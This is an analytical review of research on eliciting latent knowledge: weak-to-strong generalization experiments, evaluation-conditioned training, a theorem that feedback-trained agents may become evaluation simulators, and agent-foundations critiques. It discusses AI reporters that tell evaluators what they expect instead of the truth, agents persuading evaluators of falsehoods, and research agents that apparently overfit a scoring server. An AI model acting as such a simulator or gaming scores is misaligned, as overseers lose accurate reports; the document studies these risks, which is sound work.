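A fair test would have to create the mismatch while still letting the experimenters know the truth. The Game of Life example from the 2021 report could be adapted for this. Experimenters would train a network from scratch to predict a large grid of cells, without human text or ready-made concepts. The stand-in for a person would again see only the block counts, and the questions would again concern objects. A program with access to every cell would supply the true answers for scoring. Some rare arrangements would have to produce misleading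 counts and be left out of the training examples.

The experimenters would also need to meet these conditions:

1. The network has to use the fact in question. If they alter its representation of the object, its forecasts should change accordingly.
2. A large reader trained on the true answers should be able to recover the fact from the activations, since otherwise a failure might only mean that the network never knew it.
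3. A small reader trained on the same answers should fail, while a small reader can learn to imitate the person who sees only the counts. This is the situation ARC worried about.
4. They should repeat the test with larger and larger networks, because ARC's argument against a simple complexity penalty is about what happens as the predictor grows.

The labels are the hardest part, because the program that finds a moving pattern in the cells is itself a short translation from cells to objects. A test that relies on it could show that a network encodes familiar objects in an awkward way, but not what happens when no tidy definition exists. Experimenters could avoid this by starting from the human description, deciding that a theft takes place, and generating the detailed world from that. They would then know that a theft had happened without needing a program to recognise one, but they would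 still have to check that the predictor could work out that it had happened.

None of the test beds described here meets these conditions. The Python vault comes closest, because its sensors can mislead and the method isn't given the true labels. But its predictor had already learned from human-written code, and the vault, the diamond and the robber were ordinary Python objects and actions. An experiment on ontology mismatch may exist in work on physics simulators or game-playing programs that never mentions ELK.

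## Learning from easy questions: the weak-to-strong experiments and an impossibility theorem

Many of the methods that researchers try on planted secrets improve on the 2021 report's starting point, which is to train a model on questions people can answer and hope that it stays honest on the rest. Two works examine the starting point itself. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns, the first author of the CCS paper, worked at OpenAI with Izmailov and colleagues to measure how much a strong model can learn from a weaker supervisor. Friedl and colleagues proved in June 2026 that training of this kind cannot guarantee an honest model.

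### A small model labels data for a large one

Nobody can yet observe people supervising an AI far more capable than they are. Burns and colleagues therefore use a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman AI.

For each task they fine-tune the small model on correct labels and have it label new examples. They fine-tune the large model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included. Then they fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, to estimate what it could do under perfect supervision. Their main measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

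$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{weak-to-strong}-\text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling}-\text{weak}}.$$

A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means the student does as well as if it had been trained on correct labels.

In one of the smaller experiments, AlexNet, an old image classifier, labels photographs with 56.6% accuracy. A newer network that had learned from images without labels reaches 60.7% when it trains on AlexNet's labels and 63.7% when it trains on correct ones, so its PGR is $4.1/7.1$, or about 58%. A larger student reaches 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with correct ones. It is more accurate than the smaller student, but its PGR is only $7.6/18.3$, or about 42%, so more of its ability goes unused.

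The researchers expected some recovery because the student may already have the ability the supervisor lacks. A model that can write complicated code probably also represents whether the code does what the user asked. The labels then only have to indicate which of its abilities people want, not teach it a new one. ELK also assumes that the knowledge is already in the model.

### What the large models recovered

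The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, whose training computation spans seven orders of magnitude.

| Task | PGR from plain fine-tuning | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as ethics, common sense and sentiment | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students | An extra confidence term, which raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the largest gap |
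| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, and above 40% in some cases where the two models were close in size | A chain of intermediate models, each labelling data for the next |
| Predicting which ChatGPT reply people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Training on the text of the replies first, without the preferences, which added about 10–20% |

Students almost always did better than their supervisors, even though training rewarded them for copying the supervisors. But the weakest result came on the task closest to how developers align models in practice. Burns and colleagues conclude that training on human feedback will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

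The confidence term rewards the student for trusting itself. Let $f$ be the probability the student gives to "true", $f_w$ the supervisor's probability, and $\hat f$ the student's own answer rounded to 0 or 1. The student then trains towards the target

$$(1-\alpha)\,f_w+\alpha\,\hat f.$$

Suppose the supervisor gives a true statement a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.9. With $\alpha=0.75$, the largest value used, the target is $0.25\times0.3+0.75\times1=0.825$, so training barely changes the student's answer. Without the extra term the target is 0.3, and training pushes the student towards the supervisor's mistake. The weight $\alpha$ rises from zero over the first fifth of training, so the student learns something about the task from the supervisor before its own answers carry full weight.

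The method rounds the student's answers so that exactly half of each batch is "true", which works because the researchers had balanced their datasets. Canavan and colleagues later criticised this kind of convenience in tests of label-free methods. Burns and colleagues say the balancing usually made little difference, though it helped a lot in a few cases. None of their methods worked on every task. Intermediate models, for example, helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on preferences.

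They also did not train any model against the students' judgments. In practice, a developer would train further against the preference model, and this would search for replies that the preference model wrongly rates highly. A student that recovers 80% of the gap on ordinary examples might do much worse on those replies. The researchers list this as future work.

### When copying the supervisor is easy

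Burns and colleagues describe their setup as a general way to study problems like ELK and honesty by experiment. They take the human simulator from the 2021 report as the main way their method could fail. A student could learn to predict the supervisor's answers, errors included. With unlimited data it should do exactly that, giving a PGR of zero.

Students trained in the plain way often copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. A student that was always right would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right, and these students agreed more than that. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell, sometimes before it had gone through all the data once. Stopping training at the best moment would have raised the PGR on language tasks by about 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires knowing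 the correct answers.

Larger students copied their supervisors' mistakes less than smaller ones did. This is encouraging but could be due to the setup. The students had learned from human text, which gave them little practice at predicting a small language model's errors. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, so it may be much easier for them to imitate a human supervisor. Burns and colleagues think this difference may inflate their results.

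To test whether the student would learn the supervisor's errors, the experiments varied how easy the supervisor was to copy. In one, the supervisor was a probe that could use only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce it exactly. The student barely improved on it. Another experiment replaced the supervisor's labels with equally accurate ones whose errors were random. The student was then far more accurate than the labels it was trained on, because the errors had no pattern to learn.

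In a more extreme test, they added a sentence to each prompt giving the supervisor's verdict, so the student could simply copy it. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence term, it fell from around 0.8 to 0.046, with wide variation between tasks. A theoretical counterexample had shaped this experiment, and the results supported it. How much a student outperforms its supervisor depends at least as much on how predictable the supervisor's mistakes are as on how many there are.

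### Correct labels on easy questions

In the 2021 baseline, Christiano and colleagues assumed that people label the easy cases correctly and treated errors as secondary. In OpenAI's main weak-to-strong experiments, the difficulty comes entirely from errors in the labels, and the student's training questions are no easier than the test questions. An appendix to the OpenAI paper describes a setup closer to the 2021 one, called easy-to-hard generalization.

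Chess puzzles have difficulty ratings based on how often people solve them. The researchers fine-tuned models on correct answers to easy puzzles, with rating cutoffs from 800 to 1300, and tested them on puzzles rated 2000 or more. The fine-tuned models beat the same models without fine-tuning across all puzzles, but did about equally well or slightly worse on the hard ones. A model that had learned to play like someone who solves easy puzzles would show this pattern, but so would a model whose fine-tuning had damaged some ability it used in hard positions.

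On the language tasks, an example counted as easy if even small models reliably got it right. Even when every label was correct, training on harder examples generally produced better models, although large models trained only on easy ones often did well.

None of these questions is hard in the way the SmartVault is. A difficult chess position has no hidden information, and a stronger player could check the answer. The student also never had to choose between reporting what is true and reporting what misleading evidence suggests. Burns and colleagues add that their models had probably encountered many of the tasks in their training text, at least indirectly, whereas superhuman knowledge may never appear in any text. The image experiment avoids this last problem because its student had never seen a label, and the student still recovered about half of the gap.

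Their plan for using the method also makes assumptions that ARC's worst-case standard does not allow. They assume that a base model, before any fine-tuning, is not already pursuing goals of its own and deceiving people about them, and that concepts such as honesty will be natural to future AI systems. The 2021 counterexamples describe predictors that have no simple counterpart to the concept people need.

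### Replications, critiques and successors

OpenAI released the code. In a post, Burns, Leike and colleagues announced $10 million in grants for research on aligning superhuman AI, with special interest in weak-to-strong generalization. Other researchers soon used the experimental design and its measure. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* still describes the same three steps and formula two years later.

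The remedies have been less robust than the basic effect. EleutherAI tried several ways to improve generalization, and only a version of the confidence term showed possible signs of consistent benefit. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger gains when the two models are close in size than when the student is much larger. For example, a 7-billion-parameter student gained more with a supervisor of its own size than with a 1.5-billion-parameter one. This is discouraging for the intended use, in which the gap between people and the model would be very large. In the 2023 results, chess showed the same pattern, but on language tasks the largest students recovered more.

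*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) analyses a student that starts from one source of data and then trains briefly on a weak supervisor's labels, where both sources are biased. It shows that, within this framework, the method is not consistent, meaning that its estimates need not approach the right answer as the amount of data grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the right answer is 10, the first source centres on 13 and the supervisor on 11. Any weighted average of the two lies between 11 and 13, however much data there is. If the biases had opposite signs, some weighting would cancel them, but nobody could identify it without knowing the right answer. The paper also proposes an alternative with better guarantees, but it is impractical to use.

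*Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) raises a different concern, that a misaligned supervisor could pass its misalignment on to a stronger student. The paper does not test this, for lack of a suitable dataset.

In 2026 the problem became a test of whether AI systems can do alignment research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built agents that propose ideas, run experiments and revise them. Two of the team, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jan Leike, had worked on the 2023 paper. Anthropic describes a comparison between the agents and two human researchers, using a small Qwen supervisor with 0.5 billion parameters and a small Qwen student with 4 billion. The humans spent seven days on four promising methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 according to The Decoder, reached 0.97 after five more days and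 800 combined hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000.

According to The Decoder's headline, the results then vanished in production. One possible reason is that the agents could send their attempts to a server for scoring, so over 800 hours of attempts they may have overfit to one pair of models and one dataset. PGR suits this kind of search because it is a single number, but computing it requires the correct answers, which people won't have for the questions that matter most.

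### Telling the model who is grading

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026), Harris, Corra and colleagues try to make use of the fact that models learn to satisfy whoever grades them. They attach a description of the evaluator to every training example. For example, a model might learn how to answer a careless grader and how to answer a slightly biased one. When people use the model, they describe an ideal evaluator that did not appear in training. Harris and colleagues present the method as a response to ELK, because a model that knows the truth might also know what an ideal evaluator would reward.

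They tested it on two small tasks. In one, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on political articles, each labelled with its progressive or conservative slant, and then asked it for unbiased text. An AI grader judged 64.8% of the results even-handed, against 49.8% for a model trained on the same articles without labels. Shuffling the labels at random removed the gain, so it did not come from the extra words in the prompt. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 82.0%, so the labels reversed a little under half of the drop caused by the slanted articles.

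In the other, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model checked a user's one-digit sums. The grader's suggestibility $s$ determined how much the model earned for agreeing with the user:

| | Model says the sum is correct | Model says the sum is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The sum is correct | the larger of 1 and $s$ | 0 |
| The sum is wrong | $s$ | 1 |

Training used values of $s$ from 0.5 to 1.5, with the value written in the prompt as a label, and the test used 0. Averaged over nine runs, the rate at which the model accepted wrong sums fell from 47.9% to 21.6%, and accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. The model learned to follow the label in six runs and stayed as sycophantic as before in the other three.

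This test is easier than it looks. Whenever $s$ is below 1, the model gets more reward for rejecting a wrong sum than for accepting it, so part of the training rewarded honest checking. The model only had to keep doing this when the label dropped further. In the SmartVault, no grader in training would reward the reporter for noticing a theft that people cannot see. The political task is closer to the SmartVault case, since none of the training articles was even-handed.

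A deeper difficulty is that a model could interpret "ideal evaluator" as either someone who knows everything the model knows or a very careful person looking at the same video. The breaker in the 2021 report would choose the second interpretation, and nothing in the training examples rules it out.

### The weather reporter

Friedl and colleagues study the same kind of training with definitions and proofs. They use causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with added nodes for decisions and the rewards they earn. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent sees that variable when it decides.

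The running example is an AI that answers questions about the weather from written reports. In the diagram, temperature, rainfall and wind speed are ordinary nodes, $M_1$, $M_2$ and $M_3$. The answer $D$ is the decision node, with arrows running into it from the measurements and the question $Q$. The developers reward answers that match the measurements, so the reward $U$ depends on the measurements, the question and the answer. Whether the sun was shining is another node, $Y$, with arrows to the measurements because sunshine affects them. No arrow runs from $Y$ to the answer, because the AI doesn't see the sun, or to the reward, because the developers don't see it either.

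The diagram also represents changes in conditions. Reports from a hotter country replace a temperature distribution centred on 10°C with one centred on 20°C. If the wind gauge jams, its reading no longer depends on the wind. Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a rule that assigns a policy, or way of choosing answers, to every such change. The agent is robustly capable if each policy earns the highest expected reward possible under its change. A robustly capable reporter rewarded for being right about the actual wind would stop answering "no wind" after the gauge jams and would infer the wind from the other measurements.

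"Latent" means hidden from someone, and Friedl and colleagues point out that the 2021 report did not specify from whom. They take it to mean hidden from the person asking. In one of their examples, a drone sends its operator raw distance measurements from a laser scanner. The operator has the same data as the drone but can't interpret it, so the drone may have a much better idea of what is in front of it.

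### When honest answers are also true

The formal definitions use two models of the world, $\mathcal{M}^*$ for how it really works and $\mathcal{M}^A$ for what the agent believes. The answer $D=y$ is truthful if $Y=y$. A policy is truthful about $Y$ if it never gives a wrong answer when asked about it:

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{M}^*}(D\neq Y\mid Q=\text{“}Y\text{”})=0.$$

An honest answer, by contrast, only has to be the most probable one according to $\mathcal{M}^A$.

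They illustrate the difference with football referees. One referee has assistants who are right 99% of the time, and he calls a player offside because they wrongly report it. He is honest but mistaken, and nobody in his position could have done better. Another has assistants who are always right, but he believes they have taken bribes, so he overrules a correct report. He is honest too, but his mistake comes from a bad model of the world.

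By Theorem 4.1, both sources of error disappear above some level of capability if the answer is guessable, meaning that the agent's information always determines it. The agent's best guess is then always correct, and its honest policies are exactly the truthful ones.

The proof builds on an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt. An agent that falls at most $\delta$ short of the best possible reward under every change of conditions must have a model whose probabilities differ from the true ones by an amount proportional to $\delta$. If the answer is guessable, its true probability is 1. An agent whose probability is off by less than one half therefore gives the right answer a probability above one half and prefers it to every alternative.

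The theorem holds for almost all diagrams with one decision and one reward, under two conditions. Changes in the world must be able to change which policy is best, and the agent's answer must not affect anything else that determines its reward. The second condition excludes an agent that persuades its evaluator of something false, because the evaluator's opinion determines the reward. The weather example also shows how strict guessability is. If the measurements make sunshine 60% likely, an agent with a perfect model is still wrong on 40% of such days. A predictor that knows someone has frozen the camera, but not what happened to the diamond, is in the same position.

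Honesty in this sense also allows unhelpful answers. An agent that thinks there is a 45% chance of theft can honestly answer that the diamond is safe, though the vault's owner would want to know the probability. Friedl and colleagues define honesty as giving a best guess rather than reporting probabilities because current language models mostly make plain assertions.

### The engineer who misses a bug

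Theorem 4.1 may seem to imply that rewarding true answers will produce honesty. The other theorems cover the case where the rewards come from a fallible evaluator $E$, which rewards an answer if it matches $E$'s own best guess. An agent that reports this guess instead of its own is an evaluation simulator, which is a human simulator without the assumption that the evaluator is a person.

**Theorem 5.1** covers evaluators who make mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable if, for some question and some training conditions, the agent's best guess about the truth differs from its best guess about the evaluator's verdict:

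$$\arg\max_y \Pr(Y=y\mid o)\ \neq\ \arg\max_y \Pr(E=y\mid o),$$

where $o$ is what the agent sees. If there are learnable mistakes, every robustly capable agent is dishonest, because it earns the most by giving the evaluator's answer. Random mistakes need not have this effect. The theorem needs the same two conditions on the diagram as Theorem 4.1. The proof also relies on that theorem's result about what a capable agent believes, which requires the answer to be guessable, although Friedl and colleagues do not list this in the statement.

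Theorem 5.2, the impossibility theorem, covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training. The training strategy may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent if the evaluator would make mistakes in some conditions outside the training set and the strategy is indifferent between all agents that are robustly capable on the training set.

Their code-checking example illustrates the proof. An agent learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's verdicts. The training set contains only code for which those verdicts are right. Later the agent encounters code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find.

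| Code | Correct? | Engineer's verdict | Honest agent | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: working code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training: broken code | No | No | No | No |
| Later: subtly broken code | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Suppose an agent's goal could be either to give the answer most likely to be true or to match the engineer's answer. The same policies are best for both goals in training, so an agent that always tries to match the engineer earns full reward. On the subtly broken code, the best policy for matching the engineer is wrong every time. The training strategy may produce any agent that does perfectly in training, so it may produce this one.

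Friedl and colleagues derive the last step from a more general lemma about goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal there. The lemma holds for any two goals that agree in training and diverge badly elsewhere. In ELK, honest reporting and matching the evaluator are always such a pair if the evaluator can ever be wrong.

### How much the theorem rules out

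The theorem's conclusion follows almost directly from its premises. A strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either one. The theorem then needs only an evaluation simulator that performs perfectly in training, and the proof constructs one. Christiano and colleagues made essentially the same argument in 2021 by showing that the direct translator and the human simulator fit the same correct labels. The proof makes the conditions exact, but it gives readers who accepted the 2021 argument little reason to be more pessimistic.

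Real training is clearly not indifferent, because gradient descent favours some networks over others with equal accuracy, and developers can add further preferences. The regularizers in the 2021 report were attempts to choose a preference that leads to honesty. Theorem 5.2 doesn't apply to them, and ARC's objections to them rest on counterexamples about how large or slow an honest reporter might be.

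The abstract states the result more broadly, claiming that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour produces an honest agent with certainty. This follows only if a strategy that scores behaviour must also be indifferent between agents that behave alike in training. But a developer could score only behaviour and still use an optimiser that tends to find simple networks, and this might reliably produce honest agents if honesty happened to be simpler. The theorem doesn't rule this out, so the proof supports only the narrower version in the body of the paper.

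The framework also leaves out a network's internals. Friedl and colleagues define an agent entirely by the policies it adopts, so two networks that always behave alike count as the same agent, even if only one contains something a probe could read. They suggest that future work use interpretability to provide feedback, but in their framework a penalty on how a reporter computes its answers could appear only as an unexplained preference for some agents over others. The theorem supports looking inside models mainly by showing that feedback on behaviour is not enough by itself.

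An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025), assumes that an agent acts on a model of the world and derives bounds on how well its past behaviour can predict what it will do in new conditions. These bounds give a degree of uncertainty, while Theorem 5.2 only establishes a possibility. The theorem applies equally to a strategy that produces simulators once in a million attempts and to one that produces them half the time, though a developer would treat the two very differently.

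### A precise framework, with the same variables on both sides

Friedl and colleagues write that the field had lacked "a precise formal framework for describing and researching ELK". Christiano and colleagues had already stated conditions on a model's speed and loss, and de Blanc had written equations for translating between two models of the world. But the field had no single set of definitions covering the environment, the developers' view of it, the training and the agent's beliefs, which people could use to prove claims about honesty.

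Friedl and colleagues use their definitions to distinguish ELK from an older problem in economics and statistics. Economists have designed auctions in which bidders do best by revealing what an object is worth to them, and statisticians have designed scoring rules under which forecasters do best by reporting honest probabilities. Both approaches assume that people's goals are fixed and set the rewards in each situation so that honesty serves those goals. In ELK, training shapes the agent's goals, and the agent should still answer questions honestly after the rewards stop.

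Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the developers use the same variables. This assumption removes the problem of ontology identification, which they leave to future work and which the Alignment Research Center had treated as the core difficulty.

The theorem confirms that the two reporters can tie even when the agent and the human share concepts. But this is also the case in which the remedies it omits look most promising. If the agent has a node for the diamond, an honest reporter only has to read it, and even a crude preference for simple reporters might be enough to select that reporter. The theorem is therefore strongest as an argument against relying on feedback alone, and least useful for the problem ARC found hardest, in which the agent's concepts don't match ours.

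### What an experiment and a proof can each establish

The experiments and Theorem 5.1 overlap most closely on the supervisor's mistakes. By the theorem, a robustly capable agent copies every learnable mistake. The students at OpenAI outperformed their supervisors, and the larger ones copied fewer errors. These results are consistent with the theorem because the students were not optimal at the task they trained on, which was to match the supervisor. They trained briefly on limited data, and they did well partly because training stopped before they had learned the errors.

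The OpenAI results get closer to the theorem's conclusion as the experimental conditions get closer to its assumptions. Random errors did little harm, but errors the student could easily reproduce removed nearly all of the gain. Burns and colleagues had also predicted that a student would copy its supervisor perfectly in the limit of unlimited data. This agreement gives the theorem some relevance to practice. It also suggests that the high PGR figures depend on a gap between what training rewards and what it achieves, which better training methods might close.

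The two works differ more when the labels are perfect. Theorem 5.2 shows that the feedback doesn't prevent an evaluation simulator, but not how often one would appear. Experiments can estimate this by measuring what real networks tend to learn when the data allow more than one solution. The easy-to-hard results suggest that this tendency is often favourable on ordinary language tasks and less so on chess. But those experiments used questions with known answers and no deception, so they don't show what a network does when the evidence misleads its supervisor.

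Burns and colleagues tried supervisors that were very hard to copy and supervisors that were trivially easy to copy. Experiments between these extremes could measure more directly how easy imitation has to become before a student switches from reporting what it knows to reporting what its supervisor would conclude. Experimenters could train on correct labels, test on a known set of misleading cases held back from training, and repeat the series at several model sizes. If the switch came only when the supervisor's verdict was almost written in the prompt, developers would have some reason to rely on easy questions for a while. If larger models switched earlier in the series, the possibility in Theorem 5.2 would start to look like the default outcome.

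## How agent-foundations researchers replied, and who works on the problem now

Friedl and colleagues left aside models whose concepts differ from ours. Researchers in or near agent foundations had addressed that case directly when they replied to ARC in 2022. Abram Demski, John Wentworth and Alex Flint accepted ELK as a real problem and tried to work out what would make a translation between two pictures of the world correct. Nate Soares doubted that a solution would still work when people needed it.

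### What makes a translation correct

Demski spent a couple of weeks on ELK and wrote up his ideas in *ELK Thought Dump* (2022). He thinks ELK is fundamentally a problem about meaning. ARC had described the reporter it wanted but had not explained what makes a reading of the predictor's internal states correct.

The usual view is that a belief is true if it corresponds to the world, as a map corresponds to a territory. Demski objects that this names the relation without explaining it. Imagining an interpreter who sees reality directly doesn't help, because the theory would then depend on assumptions about what reality is made of. He prefers to imagine two limited agents, Alice and Bob, where Alice can only compare Bob's beliefs with her own.

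To compare them, Alice needs terms that work for both, such as "west" and "east" rather than "left" and "right", which depend on which way the speaker is facing. A predictor that only forecasts its own sensors represents things in terms tied to its own viewpoint, and the reporter has to translate these into terms that people share.

For a long time Demski thought the right correspondence was causal. In a good computer model of a hurricane, changing the air pressure in one place has roughly the same effects as in the real storm. But this match breaks down when a model reasons backwards from effects to causes. If a predictor sees wet streets and infers that it rained, its computation runs from the streets to the rain, even though the rain caused the wet streets. In his contest entry he tried to get around this, and he himself described a counterexample much like ARC's.

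His other idea starts from the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, in which you know something if it is true, you believe it, you would not believe it if it were false, and you would believe it if it were true. Demski asks what "would" means here. Suppose a predictor sees the first domino in a row fall and forecasts that the last one will. If someone held up the last domino, the predictor would still expect it to fall, so on one reading of "would", it never knew the outcome. He therefore interprets "would" in terms of probability, and counts the predictor as knowing a fact if its internal state reliably correlates with that fact.

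This gives a definition of the right answer. Let $t$ be the complete record of the predictor's computation, and let $P$ be a probability distribution that covers both this record and the events people ask about. The answer to a question $X$ is then

$$P(X \mid t).$$

But $P$ must already give sensible probabilities for diamonds and thieves in worlds made of unfamiliar things, which would require solving ontology identification first.

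Demski also considers using $P_H$, the probabilities a person would reach after thinking for as long as they liked. The resulting formula looks like the human simulator's, but this reporter uses everything inside the predictor as well as $v$, what a person would see, while the simulator uses only $v$. He admits the proposal comes close to asking people to look at the predictor and see what they can work out.

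He nevertheless argues that no reporter could do better. If people could see, after unlimited thought, that another reporter was more reliable, they would already have taken its answers into account, and if they could not, they would have no good reason to trust it. This seems right as a standard for trust, but it doesn't supply a method. Unlimited thought also far exceeds the computing budget ARC allows.

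A contributor to the Alignment Forum, writing as a logician, raised a related worry that an interpretation can easily fit the data by chance. Suppose a predictor has a million on-off features, all unrelated to the diamond, and the training data contain 20 yes-or-no answers. Each feature has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching all 20, so roughly one feature will probably look like a perfect reporter. More labels remove this coincidence, but a reporter can also search through combinations of features. The logician concluded that ELK becomes the problem of automating either science or the reverse engineering of networks, and preferred the second.

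### How much a reporter has to work out

In March 2022 Demski pointed out that ARC wanted its worst-case method to handle a case where the correct translation is arbitrarily complex, but that no efficient reporter exists if such a case can arise. He thought a solution would have to include an argument that such a case cannot arise.

ARC replied that a translator could become arbitrarily complex as predictors grow without becoming complex relative to the predictor. In the earlier illustration, the direct translator kept growing but always took the same fraction of a bit per node. Training the two together might therefore take only slightly more resources than training the predictor alone. ARC also said it knew of no case that seemed impossible to solve, and would want to revise the problem statement if someone found one.

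Demski wanted a definition of knowledge that would limit the reporter's work. His own probabilistic definition is too generous for this. A predictor that knows how the dominoes stand would count as knowing how they will fall, even if it never worked that out, and the reporter would have to do the calculation itself. He proposed something narrower. Take a program that reads the record $t$ and gives two outputs, whether it can decide $X$ in this case and, if it can, what the answer is. It must be right whenever it claims to be able to decide. If the program has length $K$ and takes time $T$ to run, the predictor "L-knows" $X$ in the cases the program can decide, provided that

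$$K + \log T < L.$$

His example is a book that explains a very fast way to sort lists. Someone who owns the book can use the method, so in a practical sense they know it, but someone who has only an encrypted copy does not.

The formula does not draw this line very well. Trying every 128-bit key adds only about 128 to the left-hand side, because the running time enters as a logarithm. If an honest translator takes a million bits to describe, $L$ has to be above a million, so the encrypted book counts as known. Demski was not worried about including too much, since a reporter that tells people more than the predictor knows does no harm. But the definition was meant to limit how much computation the reporter needs, and it does not do that if it admits codebreaking.

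He also conjectured that any fact a system relies on in its plans is L-known for some fairly low $L$. If so, a good reporter would expose an AI that exploits a hidden flaw in the sensors. It would be less certain to expose an AI that notices a burglar using the flaw and ignores the theft, because that AI's plan doesn't depend on the theft.

### Natural abstractions

Demski wanted a reporter that could answer anything people might ask, including questions in mathematics. Wentworth instead set aside questions in ordinary language, which he thought were harder than the rest of ELK combined, and looked at the narrower question of whether someone has put a screen in front of the camera.

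His approach depends on a hypothesis that the things people have words for are natural abstractions, which are summaries of information that turns up in many places at once. Let $X_1,\dots,X_n$ be the frames of the forecast video. A natural abstraction is a summary $F$ that makes the frames nearly independent of one another once you know it:

$$P(X_1,\dots,X_n \mid F) \approx \prod_i P(X_i \mid F).$$

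The appearance of the diamond belongs in $F$, because a tiny scratch visible in frame 10 will also be visible in frame 500.

The predictor's own probabilities could therefore reveal a swap without any labeled cases. If a thief puts up a screen showing a simulated diamond without the scratch, seeing the scratch in the early frames would not help the predictor forecast the later ones, so the later "diamond" must come from a different source.

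Wentworth also saw that an efficient predictor might never work out what happens behind the screen, since the video does not depend on it. He hoped to find this out by running the predictor's model of how objects move, even if the predictor never did. But his method would produce a single summary that mixed the wall, the diamond and the lighting together, and he did not yet have the mathematics to separate them.

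Under ARC's rules, a builder cannot assume the hypothesis, because the breaker can always describe a predictor with no counterpart to diamonds. Wentworth is betting that real predictors will have one. Experiments could help settle this for particular networks, which makes it one of the more useful disagreements about ELK.

Even if the hypothesis is true, a thief could loop old footage of the real diamond. The scratch would still be visible, and the early frames would still predict the later ones. ARC's anomaly detection is meant for this kind of case.

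### An argument that the labels are not enough

Flint and his co-authors tried to show that a certain kind of solution is impossible. In *Implications of automated ontology identification* they consider a method that takes a suitable predictor and a finite set of labelled easy cases, and returns a classifier for a question such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" Their argument runs as follows:

1. The classifier is safe, so it never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", although it may wrongly answer "no".
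2. It generalises, so it answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.
3. Two safe classifiers are still safe when people combine them. People can therefore add the newly solved cases to the easy set, train another predictor and run the method again.
4. If people can always find another suitable predictor, this stops only when the combined classifier gets every case right.
5. Some cases are so unfamiliar that people would have to adjust their concepts to describe them, and how they adjust them depends on what they value.
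6. The labels answered only factual questions, so they cannot have supplied those values.

They conclude that no such method exists, while acknowledging that they have not proved it.

They defend the fifth step with the example of a robot surgeon that turns someone's dog into its mirror image. Every organ works perfectly, but the dog starves because its body is no longer compatible with any food on Earth. A system asked whether the dog is healthy would have to know that mirroring harms dogs but not diamonds.

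Several commenters objected to repeating the training over many rounds, because no real method is perfectly safe and mistakes add up. If each round has a 1 in 1,000 chance of adding a wrong label, the chance of getting through 1,000 rounds without one is about 37%. Another commenter showed that the process can keep improving forever and still leave most cases unsolved. For example, a classifier that sorts essays by topic might learn in each round only to ignore one more blank space at the end. Others objected that repeated training cannot create information. Flint's side agreed, but answered that the rounds might be steps in one long calculation that draws out what the labels already contained. The main question is then how much information the labels contain.

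The fifth step bears most directly on ELK. ARC considers only questions with an unambiguous answer, so a reporter may call the mirrored dog an unclear case. Flint's side replies that knowing where the unclear cases begin already requires knowledge of people's values. This is a fair challenge, but the vault's owner doesn't need to find the exact border. As one commenter pointed out, a search that accepts only plans with a clear "yes" can stay well away from the unclear cases.

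Flint and his co-authors also ask for more than ARC, which allows its reporter to repeat the predictor's honest mistakes. A classifier that is safe in Flint's sense must not repeat them. In its exchange with Demski, ARC had remarked that arguments for the impossibility of ELK often involve murky cases where it is unclear whether the model knows. The dog example is different because the model may know exactly what the surgeon did, and the doubt is about the word "healthy".

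### Soares, Yudkowsky and MIRI's change of course

Soares objected in July 2022 that most research plans ignored what he calls the sharp left turn. He expects that an AI system's abilities will at some point begin to carry over to all kinds of new situations, but that whatever made it behave well will not. A reporter would fail too, because it would have learned to read the predictor as it was before this change, and its answers would go wrong just as the predictor became far more capable. This argument does not depend on the reporter being a human simulator, and it is not part of the builder-breaker game.

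Christiano replied that this seemed to amount to saying ARC might not solve ELK. On a more specific reading, Soares meant that a powerful model may gain knowledge through some process other than gradient descent, and the reporter would have to keep up with that process too. Christiano found the discussion too vague to be helpful, but acknowledged that Soares could reasonably say the same about ARC's hopes.

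Soares later tried to clarify the disagreement by listing conditions under which Christiano's kind of plan would offer little hope. One condition was that early general AI systems can make large gains outside their training conditions by methods other than more gradient descent. By Soares's account, Ryan Greenblatt, who later co-wrote the Python vault benchmark, tentatively accepted that the plan would fail under the listed conditions, but Christiano did not. This was more useful than the exchange over the summer, because people who disagree can look for evidence about how models gain abilities.

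*ELK shaving*, a sceptical post about ARC's report, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as writing that Christiano's "incredibly complicated schemes" had no chance of working before DeepMind destroyed the world. Yudkowsky was writing about Christiano's work in general and did not mention ELK. His objection is mostly a judgement about how much time is left, so no counterexample or training strategy could answer it.

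A participant in the discussion of ARC's report understood MIRI to be quite sceptical that anyone could solve ELK in the worst case. The participant also understood MIRI's visible thoughts project as an effort to encourage AI development in which systems think similarly to people, so that problems like ELK would be easier in practice. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it no longer expected technical work to succeed in time. Its agent-foundations team left later that year.

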